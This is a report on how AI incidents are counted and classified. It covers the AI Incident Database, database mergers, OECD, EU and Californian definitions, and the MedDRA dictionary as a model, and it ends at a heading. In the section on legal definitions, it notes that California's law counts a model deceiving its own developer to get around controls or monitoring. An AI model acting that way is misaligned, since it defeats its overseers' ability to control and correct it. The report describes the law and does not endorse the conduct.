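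The labels could still be wrong. A second person checked all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic. They also cite an audit of the US National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE, as evidence that inconsistent entries can change researchers' conclusions even in a mature system. Even with permanent numbers, what counts as one event depends on the rules for merging and splitting records, which can differ between registries.

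AIID already has much of what it needs to track changes in labels. The Turley incident keeps the number 506 whatever anyone calls it, and its page marks the MIT labels as machine-made. If each label also included the taxonomy's version, the date, and the model or person that assigned it, readers could see which labels came before the move from 23 subdomains to 24. AIID could then keep the old label alongside the new one, and researchers could recount earlier years under either version.

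AIID also keeps the reports, so researchers can relabel the incidents. The tracker's original tool needed only two requests to a language model per incident, so a team that wanted to count hallucinations could add one more label, recording whether the system had presented something non-existent as real. Two people would have to check a sample by hand without seeing each other's answers, and the label would need an "unknown" option for cases the reports do not settle. The count would then include Turley's incident whether the journalist wrote "hallucinated", "fabricated" or "made up".

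## Merging three incident databases into one count

Relabelling the AI Incident Database (AIID) cannot add events that its editors never accepted. Many of those events are covered by two other public collections, the AIAAIC Repository and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which is run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three into a list of 9,001 incidents to find out whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm that their AI systems later caused.

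The three collections differ in who selects the entries, what qualifies and which date an entry carries.

| Collection | How entries get in | What qualifies | Date on the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Contributors submit reports and editors select them | Alleged harm or near-harm involving AI | Date of the incident |
| AIAAIC | Curators select them by hand | Incidents and controversies | Month or year of the event |
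| OECD monitor | Software groups news articles and language models select them | Incidents (harm occurred) and hazards (it plausibly could) | Date of the news report |

Kumar and colleagues point out that AIAAIC has the widest scope, since it covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. The OECD monitor is by far the largest. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards there, compared with 1,460 incidents in AIID.

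### From records to incidents

Allmendinger and colleagues used a language model to decide which records described the same event. The procedure had five steps:

1. Join records that share an AIID number or a link to the same article.
2. Discard OECD events in which no harm occurred or AI played no part, unless an AIID or AIAAIC record covers the same event.
3. Put records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other into candidate groups.
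4. Have the model split each group into incidents. A later lawsuit, fine or recall belongs to the original incident.
5. Compare possible duplicates within AIID and AIAAIC in pairs, and merge a pair only if most of three runs agree that it is one event.

The model was instructed to keep records separate when a match was uncertain, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This rule is sensible for preserving information, but it makes the total more likely to be too high than too low.

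Of the 9,001 incidents, 2,872 come from AIID and AIAAIC combined and 6,129 (68%) from the OECD monitor. These are totals after merging, but they allow a rough estimate of how many records the merger removed. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents in the monitor a few months before this merger. About a third of what the OECD calls incidents therefore failed the screening, duplicated one another or matched a record in AIID or AIAAIC. The reduction is nearly 60% if the OECD's hazards are included.

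The screening in step 2 applied only to the OECD's events. A near miss could therefore stay in the list if AIID's editors had accepted it, but not if only the OECD had recorded it. One of the paper's example incidents is a study that ran photographs of basketball players through emotion-recognition software and found that the software rated black players as angrier. The study is useful evidence of bias, but it might well have failed a test that required actual harm.

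### What the agreement figures cover

Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled every incident from its records and the articles they cite, supporting each label with a quotation. It chose one of the 24 MIT subdomains as the type of risk. On a test of 100 incidents, its labels agreed with a human coder's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, independently labelled a tenth of the incidents. Over three runs, kappa between the two models was 0.88 to 0.90 for the type of risk and 0.66 to 0.84 for the organisation that used the system.

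Those figures are high, but the two models come from the same company and may share mistakes. The figures also measure only agreement on labels, which can be perfect even when an incident appears in the list twice.

The codebook's rules for close calls probably helped. They partly settle where an invented court case belongs in the MIT scheme. Allmendinger and colleagues put wrong information that misled someone under false information, and a wrong action, such as an agent deleting files, under lack of robustness. None of these rules separates false information from overreliance, so an incident in which a lawyer files an invented case could still go under either.

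Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, merged child-related incidents from the same three databases and had people code them. Of their 1,331 incidents, 1,143 came from the OECD monitor. On a sample of 150, two coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha (an agreement measure similar to kappa) of 0.73 for harm category and 0.67 for failure type. The two projects used different labels, so the lower scores do not show that people code less reliably than models.

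The count of false output in their data also depends on which label a researcher counts. "Hallucination/fabrication" is the main failure in 47 of the incidents. Misinformation is the harm to society in 24 and the harm to an individual child in six.

### How wide the categories are

American securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues found 1,901 incidents for which a company involved had made suitable filings before and after. They counted an incident as "missed" if neither the filing in force at the time nor the next one mentioned its type of risk.

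Half of the incidents were missed. The team tested how much that result depended on the 24 categories by repeating the match with MIT's seven broad domains, and then by counting a warning about any AI harm as disclosure.

| What counts as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category out of 24 | 50.0% | 33% | 98% |
| Same domain out of seven | 42.3% | 33% | 58% |
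| Any AI harm | 25.5% | 20% | 33% |

System failures here are false information, security weaknesses and unreliable performance. Social system harms are damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power.

The figure drops from 98% to 58% because MIT's seven categories put false information and damage to the information ecosystem in one misinformation domain, while the 24 categories separate them. Under the seven categories, a company that warns investors about inaccurate chatbot answers also counts as disclosing that its products might damage the press.

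Allmendinger and colleagues conclude that their finding holds with wider categories. Companies do miss social harms more often than system failures in every row, but the difference falls from 65 percentage points to 25 and then to 13. "Half of incidents were never disclosed" is a result for 24 categories and should be quoted with that number.

Stricter matching would instead raise the share missed. The team had two models check 94 of the incidents that companies had disclosed both before and afterwards. In 89 of them the matching passage described the harm, but Claude Opus 5.5 judged only 46 of the passages specific to that kind of system. The others were mostly general statements, such as Microsoft's "AI algorithms may be flawed". If only specific passages counted, the share missed would rise to roughly 70%. Dating every incident by its database entry instead of by when the harm began has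 a much smaller effect, lowering the share from 50% to 47%.

None of these percentages describes all 9,001 incidents. Most of the incidents involve no company that files with the American regulator, and OpenAI, which is private, is absent from the comparison. Malicious use makes up 43% of the merged list but only 8% of the incidents the team could match to filings.

### Fixing the question before counting

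Allmendinger and colleagues collected everything and then sorted it, whereas Mengesha and colleagues start from a single question. The question has four parts, known as SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. It takes the form "Among [subject] that [opportunity], how many [risk event] per [timeframe]?"

Their main example concerns chatbots and self-harm. The subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, and the opportunity arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is a conversation in which the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year. They searched AIID and the OECD monitor for matching entries, then estimated the true totals from other sources.

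| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in AIID | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count from those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases left after cleaning the OECD entries | 1 | 3 |
| Estimated conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |

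AIID's entries rose sixfold, from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the harm count rose at least 5,000-fold. Both 2024 entries were individual suicides. The 2025 entries were six individual cases, three safety tests and three composite accounts that summarised a wider problem. Almost all of the increase in the harm count came from two of the composites. One reported OpenAI's statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other assessed chatbot characters on several platforms that appeared to promote self-harm and other dangers.

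The total also mixes units, because it adds together deaths, users in distress and chatbot characters. SORT specifies what to count, which makes the mismatch visible, but it can't convert an entry about a million users into a count of harmful conversations. A trend analysis has to exclude the aggregate entries or list them in a separate column.

### Why one event becomes several entries

Mengesha and colleagues removed composite accounts and duplicates from the OECD's 77 matching entries, which left three individual cases. The duplicates result largely from how the OECD's monitor works. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service groups articles about the same event, and the monitor keeps adding articles to an event for four days. Later articles are "likely to be misclassified as a separate event".

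Suppose a teenager dies after months of conversation with a chatbot. Newspapers report the death in March, the parents sue in October, and the company settles the following year. Each new wave of coverage arrives long after the four days have passed, so one death can produce three entries in two different years. As a safeguard, the monitor uses a language model that compares each new event with the ten most similar existing ones and can group them, but the self-harm search suggests that it misses many duplicates.

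The 9,001-incident merger allows a longer gap between dates, 45 days, and a shared article can link records however far apart their dates are. The merger may still have counted some late lawsuits as new incidents. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and what date the database gave it, the median gap was 117 days, long enough to move many events into the following year.

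Other researchers count articles. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Works?*, drew on the same three sources and obtained a corpus of 9,705 news articles, a total that is not directly comparable with 9,001. They acknowledge that the databases define harm and incident differently, and pool them anyway because all three document actual or potential harm. Counting articles is reasonable for their purpose, which was to list how organisations respond to failures. It would distort a comparison of how often different failures occur, because some attract more coverage. In one set of AIID data, self-driving incidents have about 7.5 reports each and deepfake incidents about 3.8, so counting reports would give a self-driving incident about twice the weight of a deepfake incident.

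### More use, more attention or more danger

Even without duplicates, an incident count can rise for reasons other than AI becoming more dangerous, such as wider use. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026), under the heading "The Acceleration of Documented Harm", cites the *AI Index* count of 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count rose by 55% from 2024 to 2025. Over roughly the same year, ChatGPT's weekly users rose from 300 million to about 850 million, according to figures collected by Mengesha and colleagues. If overall AI use grew even half as fast, there were fewer recorded incidents per use in 2025 than in 2024.

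The remedy is to divide incident counts by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. For self-driving cars, miles driven is a good measure of exposure. American regulators received 537 reports of crashes involving automated driving systems in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, an increase of 90%. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so crash reports per million miles fell by about 42%. Companies must report these crashes, but several may report the same one, and the 2025 mileage is partly extrapolated.

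For chatbots and self-harm, the estimates imply that harmful responses fell from 60% of relevant conversations to 33%. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as "mitigating", with a probability of only 59% once they allow for uncertainty. The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The incident databases had almost no influence on the result. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by a failure rate derived from OpenAI's published tests. The fall in the rate is therefore based on OpenAI's account of its own improvement, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every other chatbot. OpenAI also ran those tests on "challenging" conversations, so the rates are probably too high for ordinary ones.

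The effect of media attention is harder to remove from the count. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on AIID. Public interest in AI produces more reports, but journalists stop covering ordinary failures as the technology becomes routine. The paper suggests that the second effect is probably much stronger.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares AIID with a more complete record from California, which requires companies testing self-driving cars to report every collision. From 2019 to early 2025, AIID recorded zero to four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, and shifting one of them by up to six months to allow for late reporting did not produce a significant match. AIID's count stayed flat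 while incidents per mile appeared to fall, though the fall was not statistically significant.

They had no such record for deepfakes, so they adjusted AIID's figures using Google searches for the word and the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The raw count began rising sharply in 2023, whereas the adjusted count jumped in March 2022. The reliability of the earlier date depends on these two proxies, and the popularity of software among programmers is a weak measure of how many people use it to deceive.

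Changes in a database's rules can look like any of these effects. The OECD replaced its classification method in November 2024 and is still applying the new one to older entries. The self-harm comparison spans that change, so part of the rise from eight entries to 77 may come from the new method. AIID's totals for past years also keep changing, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies*, so two people using copies made a year apart may correctly quote different totals for 2024.

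Researchers can identify a change of rules by running the old and new methods on the same month of news. To account for growth in use, they need an outside measure of use as a denominator, and to account for media attention, they need a record that does not depend on journalists. Recoding the entries helps only with identifying a change of rules.

### What a common codebook cannot recover

Recoding after the fact works well for events that someone recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues applied the same categories, unit and date rule to records from three databases. They could then widen the categories and report how much the result changed, which would have been impossible with the databases' original labels. They also released the quotation behind each label, so readers can check individual decisions without recoding everything.

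The main drawback of merging is that a language model now makes thousands of judgements about which records belong together, and an error in any of them directly changes the total. Aviation researchers have faced the same problem. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026) merges accident records from many national authorities, publishes a measured error rate for its removal of duplicates and keeps every contributing source. Its 10,757 occurrences with records from more than one authority show how often officials disagree about the same accident. If a merged AI incident database published its overlaps in this way, readers could see whether AIID and the OECD describe the same event differently.

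Researchers can sometimes use the overlap between lists to estimate how many events are missing from all of them. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some fish and then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. The method requires independent lists, but the AI databases draw on many of the same newspapers, so a large overlap may show only that they share sources.

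Some AI failures never reach a newspaper, and no codebook can classify a failure that nobody wrote down. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that companies are in the best position to record AI failures but avoid doing so because a written account of harm could become evidence in a lawsuit.

Definitions keep other recorded events out of the merged list, most clearly the 5,312 hazards in the OECD monitor. Some of these are probably near misses that AIID's editors would have accepted, and relabelling the 9,001 incidents cannot recover them. To count near misses consistently, researchers have to return to the original databases and apply one inclusion rule to all three before merging them.

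## What laws and the OECD define, and what they leave out

The OECD monitor lists its 5,312 hazards separately because the OECD reserves the word "incident" for events in which harm occurred. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have narrowed the scope further, mostly to serious or catastrophic harm. Their definitions, none of which has a category for false output, determine which AI failures companies have to report and therefore what an official record will contain.

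### The definitions compared

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. It lists four groups of harm: to health, to the running of critical infrastructure, to legally protected rights, and to property, communities or the environment. Under its notes, psychological harm also counts as harm to health, damage to a person's reputation as a breach of rights, and financial loss as harm to property. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to any of these harms, and near misses count as hazards.

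The EU's AI Act defines "serious incident" but not "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains the Commission's interpretation of the duty to report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident" and applies to frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. The California column below follows the summary by Sidhu and colleagues.

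| | OECD | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm threshold | Any harm in the four groups | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | Death or injury after theft of or tampering with a model, or loss of control over it; harm from a catastrophic risk |
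| Near misses | Counted as hazards | Not covered | One kind only |
| Who reports | Anyone | The provider of a high-risk system | The frontier developer |
| To whom | The OECD's monitor (planned) or a national authority | A national market surveillance authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | None | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if death or serious injury is imminent |

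The final 2026 version of New York's RAISE Act adopted California's term and definition. An earlier version had set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

California covers only one kind of near miss, in which a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must materially increase catastrophic risk. An ordinary false answer does not qualify, even if the model states it confidently.

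The OECD's monitor is public, but researchers may never see the European reports. Under the EU's draft guidance, the provider informs a national authority, which then notifies the Commission. The guidance does not mention a public list.

The definitions also don't specify what counts as one incident. Perset and Aranda included the phrase "series of events" so that many small harms could add up to a serious incident. One report could therefore cover a single false answer or ten thousand. According to Sidhu and colleagues, it is still unsettled whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or many.

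### What applies in late 2026

The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), the consultation page for the draft guidance, gave August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. In July 2026 the EU passed an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the text, the law postponed the obligations for high-risk systems and took effect on 27 July.

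According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the duty to report serious incidents now starts on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit-scoring tools. It starts on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as machinery, lifts and toys. A lack of Article 73 reports for 2026 would therefore not be evidence that high-risk systems were safe that year. The bank still describes the reporting template as "proposed".

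Article 55 separately requires makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Commission has published a template for these reports too. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The OECD's reporting framework creates no obligations. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* page lists it as active but non-binding.

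### Three events under each definition

Suppose three events occur. A lawyer is fined for filing a brief that cites a court decision invented by an AI tool. A doctor acts on a false medical answer from an AI tool, and the patient ends up in hospital. A pharmacist notices a wrong dose in an AI-written summary and corrects it before anyone uses it.

| Event | OECD | EU, Article 73 (once it applies) | California and New York |
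|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation, then a fine | Incident | Very probably not reportable | Not reportable |
| False medical answer, then an injury | Incident, perhaps a serious one | Depends on the product | Not reportable |
| Wrong dose caught before use | Hazard | Not reportable | Not reportable |

The fine is a financial loss, so the citation counts as an incident under the OECD's definition, even though the lawyer should have checked it. Article 73 would probably not apply, because a lawyer's general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system. It is also hard to describe a fine as serious harm to property, because the draft guidance judges such harm largely by whether the damaged property still serves its purpose. Even if every case in Charlotin's database of court filings had happened in the EU, Article 73 might have produced no reports.

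The medical case is less clear. The draft guidance counts a stay in hospital as serious harm. In one of its examples, which is almost the same as this case, an AI system misreads a scan, a doctor relies on it, and the patient is harmed. An indirect cause is enough if the harm would probably not have happened without the error. But the guidance also says that when the AI system is a medical device, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights. Software that reads scans for diagnosis is normally a medical device, so the injury in the example would usually fall under medical device law instead.

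A general chatbot would probably fall outside Article 73 because it is not high-risk, although its maker might have to report the injury under Article 55. That leaves high-risk systems used in healthcare that are not medical devices.

The draft guidance excludes incidents caused by users' unexpected errors, whereas the OECD's definition includes misuse. If the provider could show that the doctor had used the tool in a way nobody could have foreseen, the same injury would count as an incident under the OECD's definition but would not be reportable in the EU.

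The three events would count as two incidents and one hazard under the OECD's definitions. At most one would count as a serious incident under Article 73, and none would count under California or New York law. In December 2026 the Article 73 count would also be zero, because the reporting duty has not started.

### What the forms request about the failure

The OECD paper *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 criteria for what an incident report should contain. They were selected from 88 possible criteria in four sources, including the AI Incident Database (AIID) and a portal for product recalls. Ten of the 29 appear in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 fill gaps.

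Only seven fields are mandatory: the title, the description, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, type of harm, and how the AI system relates to the incident. The date, the country and the name of the system are optional, so a report can meet the standard even if it can't be used to count incidents by year or model.

None of the 29 is a field for the type of model failure. These come closest:

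| Field | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| How the system relates to the incident | The system was the main cause ("direct cause"), a secondary one ("contributing factor") or did not act when it should have; users relied on it too much or deliberately misused it; a person made a mistake; the system broke the law; something else |
| Incident linked to the AI model | A tick box and a short explanation |
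| Incident linked to the training data | A tick box and a short explanation |
| Task of the system | A list that includes chatbots and content generation |
| Steps to reproduce the incident | Free text |

The words "erroneous output" appear in an annex, where they help to explain "direct cause". The example there is a self-driving car that misinterprets road signals and crashes. An invented court case, a misread scan and a false accusation are all erroneous output, so the phrase would not distinguish between them.

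The answers in the first row also overlap, and submitters may tick several. A wrong treatment recommendation that a doctor accepts could count as a direct cause, a contributing factor and overreliance. The annex's example of overreliance is almost the same case.

In an earlier OECD paper, *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, Perset, Aranda and colleagues (2023) expected the OECD's monitor to help identify "the underlying causes of failure". AIID, one of the four sources for the 2025 framework, also hosts a taxonomy of technical failures. The framework leaves this detail to others and states that further guidelines on causes may be useful for particular regions or contexts.

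According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European template relies on open questions such as "What went wrong with the system?" and "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the definitive cause to a final report. (They cite the template for general-purpose models, but the serial numbers and firmware versions they describe would better suit the one for high-risk systems.) Different providers might describe the same kind of event as "hallucination", "fabricated reference" or "inaccurate output". Anyone who wanted a total would have to read and code every answer, as researchers already do with news reports.

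The draft guidance does little to clarify the wording. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. It defines a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or to achieve the performance stated in the provider's technical documentation. If that documentation gives an error rate of 5%, the provider might argue that a single false answer is within the stated performance. Whether a false answer counts as a malfunction would then depend partly on what the provider had written about its own product.

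### Proposals that would add a cause

Some researchers have designed forms and vocabularies that can record more about causes. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes 30 fields. According to the paper's comparison, six of them, including severity, cause and software version, appear in neither AIID nor the AIAAIC Repository, but the comparison covers only AIID's basic fields, not its taxonomy of technical failures.

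They also propose categories for networks and power grids. They list the causes of failure as misconfiguration, predictive maintenance error, security vulnerability and human-related error. A telephone company's chatbot that invented a refund policy would not fit any of these well. The nearest label is "AI mismanagement", a type of incident whose examples include faulty AI decisions.

Agarwal and Nene use real entries to criticise existing databases, but they do not work through a real incident with the schema. One criticism shows how hard it is to apply a shared definition. Citing the 2023 stocktaking, they argue that a copyright lawsuit over training data may not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, but Perset and Aranda's 2024 notes give copyright infringement during training as an example of harm.

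This proposal has nevertheless come closest to official use. In April 2026 the Government of India (2026) formally notified a standard called *Schema and Taxonomy of an AI Incident Database in Telecommunications and Critical Digital Infrastructure*. The standard is very probably based on this proposal, because their titles are nearly the same and Agarwal works at the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the body behind the standard. Digital Watch's *India unveils AI incident reporting guidelines for critical infrastructure* reported that the draft required the cause and severity of each incident, and that the centre planned to promote it internationally. The ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, lists an Indian proposal from June 2026 to revise a draft version for cable networks. Official status does not show that anyone has recorded an incident with the schema.

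The template that Sidhu and colleagues published in July 2026 is more general. Reporters are instructed to first describe what the system did or failed to do, without explaining the cause. A separate section has boxes for suspected contributing factors, such as a data issue, a model issue, user behaviour or gaps in governance. Reporters mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, and can correct them in later reports under the same incident number.

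An invented citation and a biased hiring decision could both go under "model issue", so these boxes would not provide a count of hallucinations either. A coder could at least work from the description of behaviour. Sidhu and colleagues do not report trying the template on real incidents.

*AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them so that software can process the descriptions. Its 56 classes distinguish the source of a risk, the risk itself, its direct consequence and its impact on people. If the risk is a false medical answer, the source might be a gap in the training data, the consequence the wrong treatment and the impact the resulting injury. The companion Vocabulary of AI Risks (VAIR) adds 402 more specific terms, including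 44 sources of risk but only four consequences and five impacts.

Golpayegani and colleagues tested both ontologies on two real cases from AIAAIC and one invented exam-monitoring tool. The real cases were Uber's use of facial recognition to check drivers' identities and VioGén, a Spanish government system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The ontologies could represent all three, but the team did the modelling itself and none of the systems writes text, so the tests don't show whether two people would describe a hallucination in the same way. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has added both ontologies to its Data Privacy Vocabulary.

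### Harm or failure type

Harm is an obvious basis for a legal duty. The 2023 stocktaking found that nearly every incident definition it reviewed, in AI and in other fields, starts with harm. People with no access to the model can usually see an injury or a fine, and a company needs to know which events it must report. A harm threshold also limits the number of reports. The draft guidance defends the restriction to serious incidents on the grounds that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that need no action. Language models produce so many false statements that a duty to report each one would be unworkable.

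However, the stocktaking acknowledges that reputational and psychological damage can be hard to measure. Whether a failure causes harm can also depend on luck. If a pharmacist catches a wrong dose one day but misses the same error the next, only the second error would count as an incident.

For this reason, some researchers also want near misses reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes events that could have caused harm. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) sets out the contents of a mandatory report, and Sidhu and colleagues describe Dixon and Frase as favouring compulsory reports of all incidents and near misses, however minor. Other high-risk industries already monitor near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

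A record of harm alone is also a poor guide to prevention. Suppose ten patients are injured after doctors follow AI advice. In some cases the model misread the patient's record, in others it invented a guideline, and in the rest its advice was right but the doctor misunderstood it. Each problem needs a different remedy, yet all ten reports could have the same severity, type of harm and answer ("contributing factor") in the OECD's mandatory fields.

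Reporters seldom know the technical cause of a failure, which often takes activity logs and a proper investigation to establish. This usual objection applies much less to the type of failure. Anyone who looks up an invented court decision can find that it does not exist, without knowing why the model wrote it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Such people could often describe a false output even if they could not explain it.

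Lawmakers can combine the two approaches by using harm to decide which events companies must report and requiring each report to name the type of failure, with "unknown" as an option. These rules would not capture near misses, but they would make the reported incidents much easier to compare.

A more serious objection is that categories fixed now will go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy based on the technology of a decade ago would put most of today's incidents under "other", while frequent revisions would make it hard to compare figures from one year to the next. Harm definitions can become outdated too, as New York's change of threshold shows, but lists of technical methods probably do so faster. A category such as "presented something non-existent as real" describes what a reader can see in the output, so it could still apply if the way models work changes.

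The history of AIRO and VAIR offers some evidence on how to limit the damage. Golpayegani and colleagues worked through seven versions of the AI Act between 2021 and 2024. The main concepts changed little, but the lists of specific terms kept changing, so the team moved those lists into a separate vocabulary. They also kept some terms that the Act had dropped. A reporting form could similarly have a few stable categories of failure and a more detailed list that its publishers update under a version number.

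## MedDRA: a shared dictionary for drug side effects

Drug companies report side effects using terms from the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA), which has a few stable top-level categories and a detailed list of terms that changes from version to version. Regulators and companies adopted it because they had been describing the same reactions in different vocabularies, much as AI researchers and incident databases do with false output. MedDRA largely solved that problem, but people still code the same event differently, and its many narrow terms can make a dangerous reaction harder to detect.

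### From several dictionaries to one

Until the 1990s, most European organisations that handled drug safety data combined WHO-ART, the World Health Organization's list of adverse reactions, with an international classification of diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had its own list, COSTART, and Japan had J-ART. Many companies modified these lists or wrote new ones. According to MedDRA MSSO's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), a company might code a drug's side effects with one dictionary during trials and another after the drug went on sale. Multinational companies had to convert data between dictionaries for different regulators, which took time and could distort the data.

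In October 1994 the ICH, a body in which regulators and the drug industry agree on technical standards, decided to create a single terminology. Its working group built on a dictionary from the British medicines regulator. The ICH approved version 2.0 in July 1997, and the first public release, version 2.1, followed in March 1999.

The European, Japanese and American regulators all adopted MedDRA. *Challenges in Coding Adverse Events in Clinical Trials* (Schroll, Maund and Gøtzsche, 2012) reports that companies seeking approval for a drug had to use it in the EU and Japan, while in the United States it was only the preferred terminology. A later paper, *MedDRA Labeling Groupings to Improve Safety Communication in Product Labels*, reports that the FDA requires it for safety reports from commercial clinical trials.

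The Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), which the ICH chose by competitive tender, keeps the dictionary up to date. Regulators, academics and healthcare providers use it for free, and companies pay a fee based on their turnover. *ICH Updates on MedDRA, New Members and Guidelines* (Mezher, 2017) reported over 5,000 subscribing organisations.

A new version of MedDRA comes out every March and September. Users propose changes, and the MSSO's medical officers decide on them. For version 29.0, released in March 2026, they processed 1,380 requests and approved 1,042, according to the newsletter RegIntelHub. Organisations that exchange reports also have to agree on when to switch to a new version, as the Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007) points out.

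MedDRA's six-month release cycle can be too slow. The version released on 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19, so the MSSO issued an extra release on 19 April with 68 new ones. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle (2025), who all work for the MSSO, acknowledge in *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* that some national authorities were slow to adopt the new terms.

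### From a patient's words to an organ class

Suppose a patient tells a doctor, "I've been queasy since I started these tablets." A coder, usually an employee of the company or the regulator, looks for the entry closest to those words. The table shows that entry and the levels above it in MedDRA's five-level hierarchy. The terms at the upper four levels come from an example in Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, and the recent counts come from LIMSWiki.

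| Level | Term for this patient | Terms at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest level term | Feeling queasy | 90,471 |
| Preferred term | Nausea | 27,163 |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | 1,739 |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | 337 |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | 27 |

The coder chooses only the lowest level term, and the dictionary determines the higher levels. Lowest level terms include synonyms and spelling variants. Analysts usually count preferred terms, each of which stands for a single medical concept. The organ classes are also the headings for side effects in the EU's official product information, under EMA's *Appendix II to the QRD templates for human medicinal products* (2026).

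A preferred term can belong to more than one organ class. Influenza, for example, comes under both infections and respiratory disorders. One class is always primary, and standard summary tables use only that class, so they don't count a case of influenza twice.

One complaint may still need several terms. A Norwegian patient who had started a migraine medicine reported feeling down, moody, worn out, unusually tired and low in energy. Garmann, Samdal and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and Challenges in Coding Ambiguous Information Using MedDRA*, judged that this should be coded as five preferred terms: depressed mood, mood swings, somnolence, fatigue and asthenia (weakness). The report would therefore add five to a count of reactions but only one to a count of patients.

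MedDRA also doesn't fully settle what to count. Schroll and colleagues criticise it for having no formal definitions of adverse events, though the 2024 guide has an appendix of concept descriptions. Trials normally report only events that are new or worse since treatment began, and Schroll and colleagues cite a 2001 study that found at least 26 ways of deciding this. If a patient reports "headache" before taking the drug and "head pain" afterwards, the second complaint is new if the analyst compares the patient's words, but probably not if they compare preferred terms. On the same test data, the different rules gave between two and seven adverse events.

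#### Severity

MedDRA's terms do not normally indicate how severe a reaction was. "Mild" and "severe" appear only where they help distinguish one condition from another, so severity needs a separate scale. Cancer trials use the US National Cancer Institute's Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which runs from grade 1 (mild) to grade 5 (death).

A trivial reaction and a dangerous one can therefore share a name and still be distinguished in the data. The orthodontic audit of chatbots, by contrast, put every untraceable citation in its lowest tier. With a separate severity grade, the auditors could have rated one invented reference as harmless and another that supported a dangerous dose as serious.

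### How often coders disagree

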